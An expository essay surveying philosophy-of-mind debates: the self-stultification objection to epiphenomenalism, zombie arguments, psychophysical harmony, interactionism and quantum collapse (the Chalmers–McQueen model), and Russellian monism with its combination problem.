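Philosophers call this the self-stultification objection, because it implies that if epiphenomenalism were true, nobody could know that it was. Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, sets it out in premises taken from William Robinson:

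1. A report that one has a certain experience can express knowledge only if the experience helps to cause the report.
2. According to epiphenomenalism, experiences do not help to cause reports of them.
3. Therefore, according to epiphenomenalism, no report of an experience can express knowledge.

If this is right, the cook who says "I am in terrible pain" gives listeners no evidence of pain and expresses nothing the cook knows. Epiphenomenalists also lose much of their evidence. Part of their reason for believing that brain events cause experiences is that people report pain after injuries, and the knowledge argument relies on Mary being able to tell that she has learned something.

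Line 2 follows from the definition of epiphenomenalism, so its defenders have to reject line 1. Robinson thinks line 1 is tempting because it fits perception. If someone knows that there is a penguin in the bathtub, the penguin must have helped to cause their belief, for instance by being seen. Knowledge of one's own experiences may not work like that. Robinson also argued that line 1 leads to a regress, because knowing about a pain would require the pain to cause another mental event, knowing about that event would require it to cause yet another, and so on. Strøm-Hansen defends Robinson's position but rejects this argument, because the cook can know about the pain through a belief caused by the pain, without also knowing about the belief.

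Robinson's main reply is that the cook would not normally report pain unless pain were occurring. The brain event that leads to the report also causes the pain, so the report is a reliable sign of it. To show that this is enough for knowledge, he compares an interactionist account in which the pain causes one brain event, which causes another, which produces the words. Nothing in the later brain event shows how it came about, and the pain caused it only indirectly, yet interactionists still think the words express knowledge. Robinson suggests that the words do so because the later event would not have occurred without the pain, and an epiphenomenalist can say the same.

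Another reply starts from how people learn words for sensations. Adults say "red" in front of red things, and a child's brain learns to link the effects of seeing those things with the effects of hearing the word. According to epiphenomenalists, the brain events that red things cause in the child also cause a certain experience. When events of this kind later lead the child to say "I'm seeing red", the report will correctly identify the experience that red things normally cause in that child, provided the brain is working properly.

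The example of the falling barometer gives these replies some support, since people can learn from a barometer that a storm is coming. But people learned to trust barometers by observing storms independently, and the epiphenomenalist has no similar way to check reports against experiences.

### Can anyone know that the laws hold?

Dwayne Moore (2012) argued that a common cause is not enough to make two events relevant to each other. In his example, a twig floating down a stream hits a rock and knocks off two grains of sand. The stream forks, and one grain stops against the bank while the other floats on for a kilometre and catches on a log. Where one grain stops has nothing to do with where the other stops.

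Strøm-Hansen answers that the grains stop where they do by accident, whereas a law connects the brain event with the pain. Moore had anticipated this reply and supposed that one grain stops only if the other does, but insisted that the grains would still be irrelevant to each other. Strøm-Hansen finds this revised example much less convincing than the original, and objects that Moore now assumes that only a causal link can make one event relevant to another, which Robinson denies.

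Moore also asked how anyone could know that the psychophysical laws hold. Epiphenomenalists accept that the same brain event could have come with a different experience, or with none. Introspection does not reveal brain events, and someone who watched a brain scan while introspecting would learn only that certain brain events and experiences had occurred together, not that a law connects them.

Michael Pauen (2006) raised a similar problem about memory. Suppose the cook always knows what the present experience is like. To discover a law, people still have to compare experiences from different times, which requires memory. But if experiences have no physical effects, the memory traces in the brain would be the same even if the earlier experiences had been different or had never occurred. Memory therefore seems to give no evidence that there are any such laws.

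Alexander Staudacher replies that Pauen asks too much, since people can know about tables and chairs without being able to prove that they are not brains in vats. Strøm-Hansen gives much the same answer to Moore. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that physicalists face a parallel doubt. For all anyone can tell by reflection, a pain might be identical to a neural property combined with a phase of the moon, while memory traces depend on the neural property alone. Memory could not reveal this, yet nobody thinks physicalists have to rule it out.

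The comparison with tables is imperfect because a table helps explain why people remember seeing it, whereas according to epiphenomenalism, yesterday's pain does not help explain today's memory of it. Epiphenomenalists can argue instead that if a brain state comes with pain now, the simplest assumption is that it also did yesterday. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes knowledge of past pains depend on the uniformity of nature rather than on memory.

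Moore's last objection is that reports of pain would be true only by luck. He compares them to a stopped clock, which gives someone a true belief about the time if they happen to look at the right moment. His reason is that in many possible worlds, the brain event behind "I am in pain" causes an itch or jealousy instead. Strøm-Hansen replies that by this standard nobody knows how the planets move, since the law of gravity fails in some possible worlds. He is right that the comparison fails, because a stopped clock is unreliable even in our world, while reports of pain are reliable in our world if the psychophysical laws hold.

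Many of Robinson's arguments are meant to show that epiphenomenalism is no more self-defeating than its rivals. Felipe De Brigard, in *Self-Stultification Objection* (2014), gives two counterarguments to one of Robinson's objections and tries to return the burden of proof to him. Interactionists and physicalists can at least say that pain helps to produce reports of pain, which epiphenomenalists cannot. Robinson has to show that this difference does not matter.

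### Acquaintance with pain

Chalmers replies, as he does to illusionists, that the cook is directly acquainted with the pain, which forms part of the cook's belief about it. This reply requires no causal link or reliable connection between the pain and the judgement. Chalmers allows that the pain may not help explain why the cook makes the judgement, but holds that its presence is enough to justify the judgement.

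If people do have this kind of acquaintance, it answers the doubts about present experience, because the cook can know that something hurts without knowing any law. But yesterday's pain is not part of today's belief, so Pauen's problem about memory remains. Acquaintance also does not explain how the cook's words convey the knowledge to anyone else. The brain would have produced the same words without the pain, so a listener still has to rely on the laws that connect brain activity to pain.

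### Zombies who write about consciousness

The difficulty is most striking when people talk about consciousness. If the physical world is causally closed, every word in *The Conscious Mind* has a physical explanation that does not mention consciousness, and Chalmers's zombie twin wrote the same book. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. He accepts that consciousness may be irrelevant to explaining what he says about it, and relies on his acquaintance with it to show that he knows something his twin does not.

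Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a widely read online essay, *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), that if something other than consciousness makes philosophers write about consciousness, it would take something like a miracle for their writing to be correct. Psychophysical laws could make the writing correct every time, so no particular sentence would be true by chance. But it would still be remarkable that the laws produced just the experiences that philosophers' brains would cause them to describe anyway.

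The philosopher Nigel Thomas (1996) asked what zombies are doing when they talk about experience. Suppose the cook's zombie twin smells roasting coffee and says "I love that smell!" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas held that any account of such remarks leads believers in zombies into "serious trouble". The twin can hardly be lying, because it has a state that works just like a sincere belief. If its remark is true, its word "smell" must refer to something physical, and a physicalist will ask why our word refers to something else. If the remark is neither true nor false, our own words get their meaning from something that played no part in causing us to say them.

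The remaining answer, that the twin is mistaken, fits best with what Chalmers says about zombies who claim to be conscious. The difficulty is that the same brain processes then lead us to the truth and the twin into error. Chalmers can reply that we have evidence the twin lacks. The twin would say the same, but that does not show that we are wrong, just as a dreamer's insistence that they are awake does not show that everyone is dreaming.

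### Does the zombie argument assume epiphenomenalism?

Zombies lack experience but behave as we do, so anyone who takes them seriously may seem to believe already that experience has no effects. John Perry made this charge in 2001, arguing that zombies are possible if and only if epiphenomenalism is true, and that only someone who was already an epiphenomenalist would have a reason to think them possible. If he is right, the zombie argument begs the question.

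Chalmers replies that the argument starts from the premises that zombies are conceivable and that whatever is conceivable in the relevant sense is possible, rather than from the possibility of zombies itself. Each premise is accepted by some philosophers who reject epiphenomenalism. Type B physicalists accept the first, while David Lewis, Richard Swinburne and the later Jackson accept the second. Few of them accept both, but each premise has support that does not come from epiphenomenalism. Perry answered that he would reject the second premise, and Chalmers took him to have conceded that the argument does not beg the question.

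Zombies are also compatible with interactionism. Chalmers allows a zombie world in which something else causes the physical events that experience causes here, and one in which nothing does and some physical events have no explanation. Sepetyi (2021), in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*, describes two stranger cases. A demon who knew every physical fact might maintain a copy of our world that runs a minute late, correcting each deviation as soon as it occurred. Or, if physics is indeterministic, every particle in a zombie world might happen to move as it does here, which would be absurdly improbable but not impossible.

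An interactionist who finds this too far-fetched can use a dilemma from Andrew Bailey. If the physical world is not causally closed, physicalism is false. If it is closed, zombies are possible, and physicalism is still false. A physicalist will deny that closure makes zombies possible, so the dilemma does not replace the zombie argument. It shows only that an interactionist can use the argument without granting that our world is closed.

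### Kirk's pictures on the soles

Perry's charge has a weaker version that is harder to answer. Someone who can coherently conceive of a zombie world can presumably also conceive of adding inert experiences to it. Epiphenomenalism would be true in the resulting world, even if they think it is false in ours. So if epiphenomenalism is incoherent, rather than merely false, zombies must be inconceivable too.

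In *Zapping the Zombies*, Kirk argues that epiphenomenalism is incoherent. People attend to their experiences, compare them and think about them, as when a drinker compares the tastes of two wines. These activities involve storing and retrieving information, which requires some events to cause others. Experiences that have no effects cannot play this causal role, so the epiphenomenalist has to attribute these activities to the body. Kirk then asks what could make the body's processes be about the experiences.

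Kirk imagines a zombie twin called Zob. A change in the laws of nature makes the visual processes in Zob's brain produce moving coloured pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures match those processes in every detail, so anyone who looked at them would see a record of what was in front of Zob. But Zob never notices them, and nothing in his brain is about them. Kirk then supposes that Zob's brain instead produces experiences, which also match what happens in the brain without affecting it. He sees no reason why Zob should be any more aware of these experiences than he was of the pictures.

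Kirk considers how the two cases might differ. The experiences are non-physical, but that does not make them objects of thought. They are also invisible, so they are harder to reach than the pictures, which Zob could at least see if he looked. If experiences represent the world because it causes them, or because they match it, then the pictures represent it too.

Howard Robinson suggests that the epiphenomenalist can adapt William Robinson's reply about reports and say that a thought can be about an experience because the two have a common cause. Sepetyi doubts this because he finds it plausible that a thought about a particular real thing needs a causal link to that thing. Similarly, a person who hallucinates a table is not seeing the real table that happens to stand in the same place.

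Sepetyi's own answer is that Kirk assumes noticing and thinking are physical. A dualist can say that conscious thought is as non-physical as pain. The cook's brain could then cause the pain, and the pain could cause a non-physical thought about it, even if neither had any physical effects. Kirk rules this out, arguing that physical events already cause every experience. But Sepetyi points out that a brain event can cause a thought indirectly, by causing a pain that causes the thought.

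Alternatively, having an experience may itself involve being aware of it. Kirk himself came to agree with Chalmers that nobody could have an experience without being in some kind of contact with it. Sepetyi compares a pain and the awareness of it to the sides and angles of a polygon, which cannot exist apart although neither causes the other. Kirk's comparison with pictures on the soles of the feet would then fail, because those pictures can exist without anyone being aware of them. The suggestion covers only present experience, and Sepetyi agrees that a thought about an earlier pain needs a causal link.

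These answers defend the conceivability of zombies better than they defend epiphenomenalism. A dualist who adopts them can no longer hold that the mind is physical except for experience. If thoughts are also non-physical and have no physical effects, the cook's thought "this hurts" does not cause the cook to say so, and the problem about reports comes back.

### Evolution and the polar bear's coat

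Karl Popper and John Eccles, among others, objected that epiphenomenalism conflicts with evolution. Natural selection can favour a trait only if the trait affects what organisms do. If consciousness evolved because it was useful, it must have effects.

Jackson answered in 1982 with the polar bear. Its thick coat evolved because warmth helps the bear survive in the Arctic. The coat's weight slows the bear down, but evolution could not produce the warmth without the weight. Traits can therefore evolve as by-products of useful ones. Experience might likewise be a by-product of brain processes that help animals survive.

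The weight of a coat has effects, unlike experience as Jackson then understood it, but the example only needs to show that not every evolved trait exists because it was useful. Chalmers adds that if fundamental laws connect brain states with experiences, those laws do not depend on whether any conscious creatures evolve, so evolution only has to explain why creatures with the right sort of brain exist.

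### James's question about pleasure

William James raised a harder objection. Eating and drinking are usually pleasant, and burns are painful. If pleasure and pain affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this, because animals that enjoyed burns would not have lived long. But if feelings have no effects, an animal that felt agony when it ate and delight when it burned itself would behave exactly as we do and survive just as well, so natural selection could not favour one over the other. The epiphenomenalist seems to have to accept the match between feeling and usefulness as a brute fact.

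Jackson's by-product reply does not help, because it explains why experiences exist but not why they suit what animals do. The physicist Adrian Kent still finds James's argument convincing. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he says that consciousness without effects would be "implausibly fine-tuned", since it would seem designed to motivate behaviour that it does not influence. He also mentions a proposal to test the argument's implications by looking for departures from quantum theory on a quantum computer.

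William Robinson replies by distinguishing two kinds of system in the brain. Sensory systems produce experiences such as tastes, while a reward system makes an animal continue or repeat what it is doing. Both affect behaviour, so natural selection can make them work together. For example, an animal that needs sugar will evolve a reward system that responds to sweetness. Robinson claims that "pleasure" refers, in any possible world, to whatever the reward system's events cause in consciousness. If he is right, pleasure accompanies useful activities because the reward system responds to them.

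Robinson's definition explains why the word "pleasure" applies to what accompanies useful activities, but James was asking about the feeling. Suppose the laws had connected the reward system with the feeling we have when we are burned. Under Robinson's definition, people in that world would have to call that feeling "pleasure", but they would spend their lives pursuing something that felt like a burn. Robinson still needs to explain why our laws are not like that.

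### Psychophysical harmony

Recent philosophers have widened James's question to cover much more than pleasure. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett describe two kinds of fit between experience and the rest of the mind. One of these, normative harmony, a term from Adam Pautz, means that experiences give people reasons for what their brains already make them do. Pain gives the cook a reason to avoid the stove, and the brain state that comes with pain causes the cook to avoid it. Similarly, the brain state that makes someone say "this is round" comes with an experience as of something round, which justifies the statement, rather than one of a triangle or random static.

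Semantic harmony means that people's reports about their experiences tend to be true. Some of this harmony is easy to explain. If everyone's red and green experiences changed places, the meanings of their colour words might change too, so their reports would still be true. But people also say that one experience is more like another than like a third, or that an experience is bad in itself, and many conceivable laws would have made such statements false.

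Cutter and Crummett compare two machines. One always crunches just before it prints "HIGH" and buzzes softly before it prints "LOUD". A common cause inside the machine would explain this regularity completely. The other machine makes a high note before "HIGH" and a loud noise before "LOUD". A common cause would explain why these sounds and words occur together, but not why the words describe the sounds. Similarly, Robinson's account of self-knowledge explains how reports can be reliable if the laws are right, but not why the laws fit what people were going to say.

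Evolution does not explain the fit either, because it cannot change the psychophysical laws. Simplicity also fails to explain it, since the simplest laws might have connected every physical state with the same experience of a buzzing noise. Cutter and Crummett conclude that harmony is strong evidence for God, or for something else that directs the world towards what is valuable. In their example, which uses invented numbers, harmony is 50 times as likely given theism as given atheism, so someone who thought atheism ten times as probable as theism should then think theism five times as probable as atheism.

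A naturalist can reply that pain gives people a reason to avoid it only because they are disposed to avoid it. On this view, the burning feeling would not have been bad if it had made people seek out its cause, so it is no coincidence that people avoid pain and have a reason to. Cutter and Crummett answer by imagining a bodiless mind that has exactly the same experience as someone under torture. The experience causes no behaviour, yet it seems just as bad. This answer is persuasive for intense pain, though it relies on the same sort of imagined case as the arguments for dualism.

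Pautz considers harmony a serious problem and says he has no good solution, but he rejects the theistic one. He asks why we shouldn't also believe in a God who loves cheese, given how much of it there is, or a God who loves suffering. Cutter and Crummett reply that a God who knew what was valuable would have a reason to bring it about, while a special love of cheese would be arbitrary. They allow that suffering may count against theism but think that harmony could outweigh it. Naturalism Next's *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023), a long blog post by opponents of the argument, reports that the argument spread rapidly among online defenders of religion.

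The calculation is the weak point because it needs the probability that the laws would be harmonious if nobody designed them, and there is no agreed way to distribute probability over every conceivable psychophysical law. Someone who doubts that such a probability exists can still find the harmony puzzling and ask which theories have to explain it.

### Who has to explain the fit?

James thought his argument favoured interactionism, but interactionists face a version of the same problem. Suppose pain does make a cook avoid hot stoves. It seems that the laws could have been different, so that burns caused delight and delight made people pull away. Natural selection would not have favoured either arrangement, since the behaviour would be the same. The claim that experience has effects is therefore not enough to explain why feelings suit the behaviour they cause, just as letting a machine's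 sounds influence its printing would not by itself make the printed words describe the sounds.

Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that this is not really conceivable, because if pain has any effects, it must dispose its subject to try to get rid of it. Cutter and Crummett agree only about effects within the mind. They see no contradiction in a pain that directly puts out a candle on the other side of the world, or that moves particles in the brain in ways that do not help anyone avoid it. An interactionist who follows Mørch therefore also needs to explain why trying to avoid pain moves the body in the right way. With that explained, natural selection could account for why pain accompanies harmful activities rather than useful ones such as eating, because animals that felt pain when they ate would try to stop eating.

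Bradford Saad proposes a law under which each experience causes, within limits, the physical state most appropriate as a response to it. This would explain harmony, but it makes facts about what is appropriate part of the basic laws of nature. Cutter and Crummett add that an epiphenomenalist could propose a similar law in the opposite direction, with each brain state causing the experience that best fits what the brain state does. Interactionism then has no advantage on this point, unless Mørch is right that pain by its nature pushes people away from what hurts.

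Type B physicalists face the problem too, even if the identity of pain with a physical or functional state needs no explanation. They accept that nobody could have known a priori which state pain is, and most of the candidates do not cause avoidance. Cutter and Crummett conclude that type B physicalism gives no more reason to expect harmony than dualism does. Type A physicalists can answer more easily, because on their view a state that made the cook scream, pull away and dread the stove could not have been pleasure.

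## Two views on which irreducible consciousness has effects

A person can accept the arguments against physicalism and still believe that a cook with a burned hand reaches for the tap because it hurts. Interactionists hold that the pain is non-physical and affects the brain, so they reject causal closure. Russellian monists accept causal closure and hold that experiences, or their ingredients, are the intrinsic nature of the physical causes.

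### Interactionism without souls

A property dualist can be an interactionist without accepting Descartes's immaterial mind. In the version Chalmers describes, psychophysical laws run in both directions, from brain states to pain and from pain to later brain states. Some particles in the brain would then move in ways that physical laws alone do not explain.

Such a dualist can still use the zombie argument, provided P describes only what happens physically and does not add that physical causes are enough to bring it about.

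*How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (2019) separates two objections to interactionism that people often conflate. The first is that mind and matter have no interface through which they could affect each other. Chalmers answers that Newton's physics revealed no such interface for gravity either; the law of gravitation was basic, and psychophysical laws could be too. The second objection, which has been far more influential, is that interactionism conflicts with physics.

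### How scientists came to accept closure

In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (Papineau 2005), David Papineau argues that belief in closure has followed changes in science, not philosophical fashion. He starts with Descartes, whose physics conserved the total "amount of motion", the sum of each body's mass multiplied by its speed, regardless of direction. A mind could therefore change the direction of particles in the brain without changing the total. Leibniz replaced this law with the conservation of kinetic energy and of momentum, which does depend on direction. In his physics, only impacts change a body's motion, so the mind could not affect it. Leibniz concluded that God had arranged for mind and body to correspond without affecting each other, not that the mind is physical.

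Newton's physics again allowed the mind to affect matter, because it permitted forces that act without impact and set no limit on how many kinds there could be. His followers added chemical, vital and mental forces to gravity. In the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists accepted that the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), this principle still allowed mental forces, but they had to obey strict laws, since a force that arose spontaneously might increase the total. "Nervous energy" originally meant energy that the mind stored and then released in action. Belief in such forces declined in the twentieth century, when physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found nothing that required forces beyond those found outside living bodies.

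Papineau considers this physiological research the most important evidence for closure. It also suggests an answer to Hempel's worry about defining "physical". For this purpose, the word can just mean "neither essentially mental nor biological". Closure then implies that physicists will never need a basic mental force, whatever else they discover.

This evidence is not conclusive, and scientists have given up closure before, when Newton's physics replaced Leibniz's. Chalmers notes that experiments have not ruled out effects of consciousness, and that physicists could in principle add a mental force to the four basic forces they now recognize. But he admits that this would be a significant revision, and that cognitive science offers little direct evidence for it. If pain moves particles in the brain, some neurons should behave in ways that electrochemistry cannot explain, and physiologists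 have found no such neurons.

Conservation of energy supports this case less than many philosophers suppose. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) accepts that interactionism would violate conservation, at least if we set quantum mechanics aside, but denies that this is an objection. Physicists expect energy to be conserved because the laws are the same at all times. If minds affected matter at certain times and places, that symmetry would fail there, and so there would be no reason to expect conservation. A critic who insists that the cook's brain conserves energy is therefore assuming that no non-physical mind acts on it. A better argument is that physiologists, who can look for such an influence, have not found one.

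### Does chance leave room?

According to quantum mechanics, some physical events happen by chance, and an interactionist might suggest that the mind decides how they turn out. Papineau replies that earlier physical events fix the probabilities even when they do not fix the outcome. A mind that made any difference would have to change those probabilities, which would again violate closure. *Varieties of Causal Closure* describes this as the usual way to extend closure to chance events, but adds that it fails if nothing fixes even the probabilities of some quantum events.

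Chalmers thinks quantum mechanics leaves more room for consciousness to have physical effects. Physicists describe a system by its wave function, which can put an electron in a superposition of two positions. Most of the time the wave function changes smoothly and predictably, according to the Schrödinger equation. On the textbook account, it also collapses into a definite state whenever someone makes a measurement. The result is random, and a formula called the Born rule gives the probability of each possibility. But a measuring instrument is made of particles that should also obey the Schrödinger equation, so when it measures the electron, it should join the superposition instead of ending it. The textbook account does not explain what distinguishes a measurement from other physical interactions.

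The physicist Eugene Wigner proposed in 1961 that consciousness causes the quantum wave function to collapse. Many writers credit the idea to John von Neumann, but *Between Myth and History* (2025) argues that it is far from clear that he held it. Chalmers finds it ironic that philosophers reject interactionism because it conflicts with physics, while physicists reject Wigner's proposal because it is dualist. Someone who already has reasons to be a dualist need not be persuaded by the physicists' objection.

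### The Chalmers–McQueen model

*Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (Chalmers and McQueen, 2021) gives the most detailed recent version of this idea. Chalmers and McQueen explore it without endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation, on which the wave function never collapses.

In their simplest model, consciousness can never be in a superposition. Suppose an electron is in a superposition of positions *a* and *b*, and an instrument measures it. The instrument is not conscious, so it enters a superposition of showing *a* and showing *b*. When the cook looks at it, the superposition spreads to the cook's eyes and then through the brain. If it reached the brain states that go with seeing *a* and seeing *b*, the cook's experience would be in a superposition too. Since that cannot happen, the cook sees either *a* or *b*, with the probabilities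 given by the Born rule. The brain, the instrument and the electron all become definite at the same moment.

This model fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement stops a system from changing. A system moving from one definite state to another has to pass through superpositions of the two. If it is measured after a very short time, the probability of finding it in the new state is proportional to the square of that time. If physicists divide a period into *n* equal parts and measure after each, the probability of a change is proportional to 1/*n*² at each measurement, and so to about 1/*n* over the whole period, which falls to zero as *n* grows. A property that can never be superposed behaves as if it were being measured continuously, so it can never change. If consciousness were such a property, nobody could wake from a nap, and a universe that began without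 consciousness would never have acquired it.

Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow superpositions of experiences but make them unstable. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle, who compares collapse to a gambling game. If one player has $60 and the other $40, and they bet a dollar on each coin toss until one runs out of money, the first player wins 60% of the time. Similarly, the parts of a superposition gain and lose weight at random until one has all of it, and a part's initial weight is its probability of ending up with all of it. In the new model, this process runs faster the more the superposed experiences differ.

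The model needs a mathematical theory of consciousness to measure how much two experiences differ. Chalmers and McQueen use Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory as an example. Its best-known quantity, Φ, measures how far a system's causal powers go beyond those of its parts, which the theory takes to be the amount of consciousness. Differences in Φ would not be enough to cause the right collapses, because someone watching a screen in a superposition of green and blue might be equally conscious whether they saw green or blue, and then nothing would collapse. The model therefore uses another of the theory's quantities, the "Q-shape", which represents the structure of the whole experience.

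This repair weakens one motive for the proposal. Wigner thought consciousness must cause collapse because a superposition of experiences seemed absurd, but the new model requires such superpositions, if only brief or slight ones. These would differ from double vision, which people can notice and report. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that the superpositions might be experiences of an unfamiliar kind that nobody can introspect, and they consider this a significant drawback.

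### What experiments could show

The model is testable because collapse destroys the interference patterns that a superposition produces. In 2019 physicists detected interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. If collapse is fast, this result counts against theories on which molecules this simple are conscious and so collapse their own superpositions.

Under the standard form of Tononi's theory, even a pair of units is conscious if they keep swapping their states. A quantum computer could put such a pair in a superposition of two Q-shapes. An experiment in 2016 came close, but its circuit lacked the necessary feedback. Finding interference would refute the combination of Tononi's theory with fast collapse. Chalmers and McQueen expect that result, and write that it would be "foolhardy" to bet against larger and larger superpositions. A defender could then say that consciousness requires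 a higher Φ, or that collapse is slow. Either change would make the proposal harder to refute, but would rule out a simpler version.

The most informative experiment would isolate a conscious person and look for interference between two of their experiences. Interference would count strongly against the view that consciousness collapses the wave function. Its absence would support the claim that people cause collapse, but would not show that their consciousness is responsible, because if an experience and a brain state always occur together, no experiment can tell which of them causes the collapse. A physicalist who holds that the experience is the brain state could even accept the whole theory.

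So there could be a "quantum zombie" world, in which the brain state causes the collapse and people act as they do here. Chalmers and McQueen reply that in our world consciousness is the actual cause, even if something else could have caused the collapse instead. But they accept that consciousness contributes only something like a roll of the dice. Since collapses obey the Born rule, the cook is no more likely to say "it hurts" than if an unconscious property caused the collapse. Experiences of choosing could instead make intelligent actions more likely, but Chalmers and McQueen do not find that idea attractive.

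The theory therefore departs from closure less than one might expect. The earlier physical state, together with the psychophysical laws, still fixes the chances of everything the cook does. But the collapse has no immediate physical cause, because the physical state produces it only by way of an experience. This causal role for experience is enough for interactionism, but most people mean more than this when they say that the pain made the cook reach for the tap.

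Most physicists remain unconvinced. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), a review, calls the hypothesis discredited and quotes the physicist John Bell, who asked whether the world's wave function had to wait thousands of millions of years to collapse, until there was a living cell, or even someone with a PhD. Such a wait would be strange but not contradictory. A more serious difficulty is that quantum mechanics does not require consciousness. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) describes a theory that reproduces quantum phenomena without any real collapse. DeBrota and List recall that Chalmers once warned against a "Law of Minimization of Mystery", the temptation to assume that two mysteries must have a common source. Physics leaves open the possibility that consciousness plays the role interactionists propose, but so far provides no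 evidence that it does.

### What has mass?

Russellian monists start from what physics leaves out. Stubenberg (2016), in *Notes to Neutral Monism*, quotes Chalmers's remark that physics describes the role of mass, which includes resisting acceleration, but not the property that plays this role. With a ball, we know both its tendency to roll when pushed and the property that explains it, its roundness. Russellian monists think something must similarly underlie the tendencies of a particle with mass.

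Roundness can't serve as a model for this property, since a ball is round only because of how its parts are arranged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* explains that the view requires properties, often called quiddities, that do not consist in relations of any kind. Some philosophers deny that quiddities exist and think the world consists only of structure. Russellian monists find it implausible that relations could exist without things that have a nature of their own to stand in them.

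In 1928 the astronomer Arthur Eddington gave a reason for linking quiddities to consciousness. Physicists know atoms only through instrument readings. Measuring the cook's brain would also produce instrument readings, but in this one case the cook knows something about what lies behind them, namely the pain. Eddington suggested that what lies behind other readings may be similar.

On the panpsychist version, quiddities are experiences, though probably nothing like ours. On the panprotopsychist version, they are protophenomenal, meaning that there is nothing it is like to have one, but enough of them in the right arrangement constitute an experience. Physicists need not change their equations on either version. When charged particles cross the membranes of the cook's neurons, closure holds, and the quiddities behind the charge are part of the physical cause.

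### Zombies and the word "physical"

The conclusion of the two-dimensional argument allowed for this view because the zombie twin people conceive of might share the cook's structure but not the cook's quiddities. Mary's ignorance has a similar explanation, since her black-and-white lectures taught her about structure but not about quiddities.

Whether this rescues physicalism depends on what "physical" means. In *Two Conceptions of the Physical* (2001), Daniel Stoljar distinguished a theory-based sense from an object-based one. In the theory-based sense, a property is physical if physical theory describes it. In the object-based sense, a property is physical if a complete account of the intrinsic nature of ordinary physical objects, such as stones and tables, would have to include it. In each sense, properties that supervene on such properties also count as physical. Mass, understood as a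 tendency to resist acceleration, is physical in both senses. Physical theory does not describe the quiddity behind mass, so that quiddity is physical only in the object-based sense.

Zombies then threaten only physicalism in the theory-based sense. Chalmers considers the remaining disagreement terminological. Russellian monists who believe the same things about the world can either count quiddities as physical and call zombies impossible, or count them as non-physical and call zombies possible. But if the intrinsic nature of a stone turned out to consist of tiny experiences, the object-based definition would make those experiences physical, and few physicalists would think this vindicated their view. They usually mean to exclude basic mental ingredients, so panprotopsychism is closer to what they want.

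Amy Kind objects that Russellian monism does not settle whether consciousness is fundamental, because panpsychists hold that it is and panprotopsychists deny it, much as dualists and physicalists disagree. Torin Alter and Sam Coleman answer that the view was never meant to settle that question, only to provide a better framework for discussing it.

### The combination problem

Even if every particle in the cook's brain has an experience, it is hard to see how these experiences add up to one person feeling the pain of a burned hand. William James argued in 1890 that a group of subjects could exist without any further subject made up of them. It seems conceivable that every particle in the brain has its own experience while the cook feels nothing. This repeats the zombie argument with quiddities added to the physical facts. A Russellian monist who relies on the original argument needs a reason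 to reject the new version.

Chalmers states another form of the problem. The cook's experience is unified and has smooth stretches of a single quality, such as the whiteness of a wall, but a vast number of separate microscopic experiences should produce something more like a jagged collection of spikes.

Derk Pereboom considers the reply that introspection may miss the parts of an experience. A taste can seem simple even if it combines sweet, sour and salty elements, so the whiteness might also have parts that nobody notices. This would explain why experience does not seem to be composed of quiddities, but not how they compose it. The tastes in the example also belong to one subject already.

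Panprotopsychists avoid the puzzle about how subjects combine, but they face what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "revenge" problem. If Mary's lectures had also covered protophenomenal properties, it seems that she would still not know what red looks like. Alter replies that perhaps no one could teach her about them in the colourless language of science. That may be true, but the reply protects the theory by leaving its central properties unknown. Interactionists have no combination problem, because they can say that a law connects the state of a whole brain directly with a single experience.

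If a Russellian monist borrowed this answer and said that quiddities cause the cook's pain by a special law instead of constituting it, the pain would be something additional to the quiddities. It would need physical effects of its own, so the theory would face the same objection from closure as interactionism.

### Does the pain do anything?

The main attraction of Russellian monism is that it is supposed to let experience have effects without breaking causal closure. Robert Howell doubted this in 2015. If a quiddity Q1 underlies negative charge in our world, but another, Q2, could have done so instead, electrons with Q2 would have behaved in exactly the same way. Howell concludes that quiddities are "just along for the causal ride".

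The conclusion does not follow, because a match can light a fire even though a lighter would have lit it too. The same answer worked against Lewis's argument about the taste of Vegemite. But the kind of effect matters, since people believe that the cook avoids the stove because of how the pain feels. If any other quality could have filled the same place in the structure, the feeling itself does not explain the avoidance. The quantum zombie raises much the same difficulty for interactionists.

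Even if quiddities each have effects, it does not follow that the cook's pain, which they compose, has any. Russellian monists can answer that this is the general question of how large things have effects when their parts do, which arises equally for hurricanes and hearts. That reply is fair only if quiddities constitute the pain, so it depends on solving the combination problem.

### Powers and qualities

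Some philosophers reject Howell's assumption that a different quiddity could have underlain negative charge. Shoemaker's causal essentialism, the view that a property has its causal powers essentially, is not enough to answer him, because two different qualities might share the same essential powers. John Heil and Jonathan Jacobs defend different versions of a stronger theory, the theory of powerful qualities. On its strongest version, a quality and the corresponding power are one property, so anything with the power must have the quality.

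If this is right, and such qualities constitute the cook's pain, zombies are impossible. A twin whose particles had all the same powers would have the same qualities, and so the same pain. People could still conceive of the twin as feeling nothing, because physicists' descriptions of the powers do not convey the qualities.

A dualist will ask how anyone could know that the quality and the power are identical. If reasoning alone could not reveal this, the identity looks like the strong necessities that Chalmers rejects in type B physicalism. Mørch's suggestion about pain helps somewhat, since it is at least plausible that nothing could feel like agony without making its subject inclined to escape. Nobody can make a comparable claim about electrons, because nobody knows what quality they are supposed to have.

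Causal essentialism has less bearing on whether zombies are possible when combined with ordinary dualism. If the powers essential to charge are only those that physicists describe, they do not include the power to produce pain, so a world could have real charge without any experience. A dualist could instead hold that matter essentially has the power to produce pain in a suitably organized brain. No world with our kind of matter would then contain zombies, but the pain would still be distinct from the brain.
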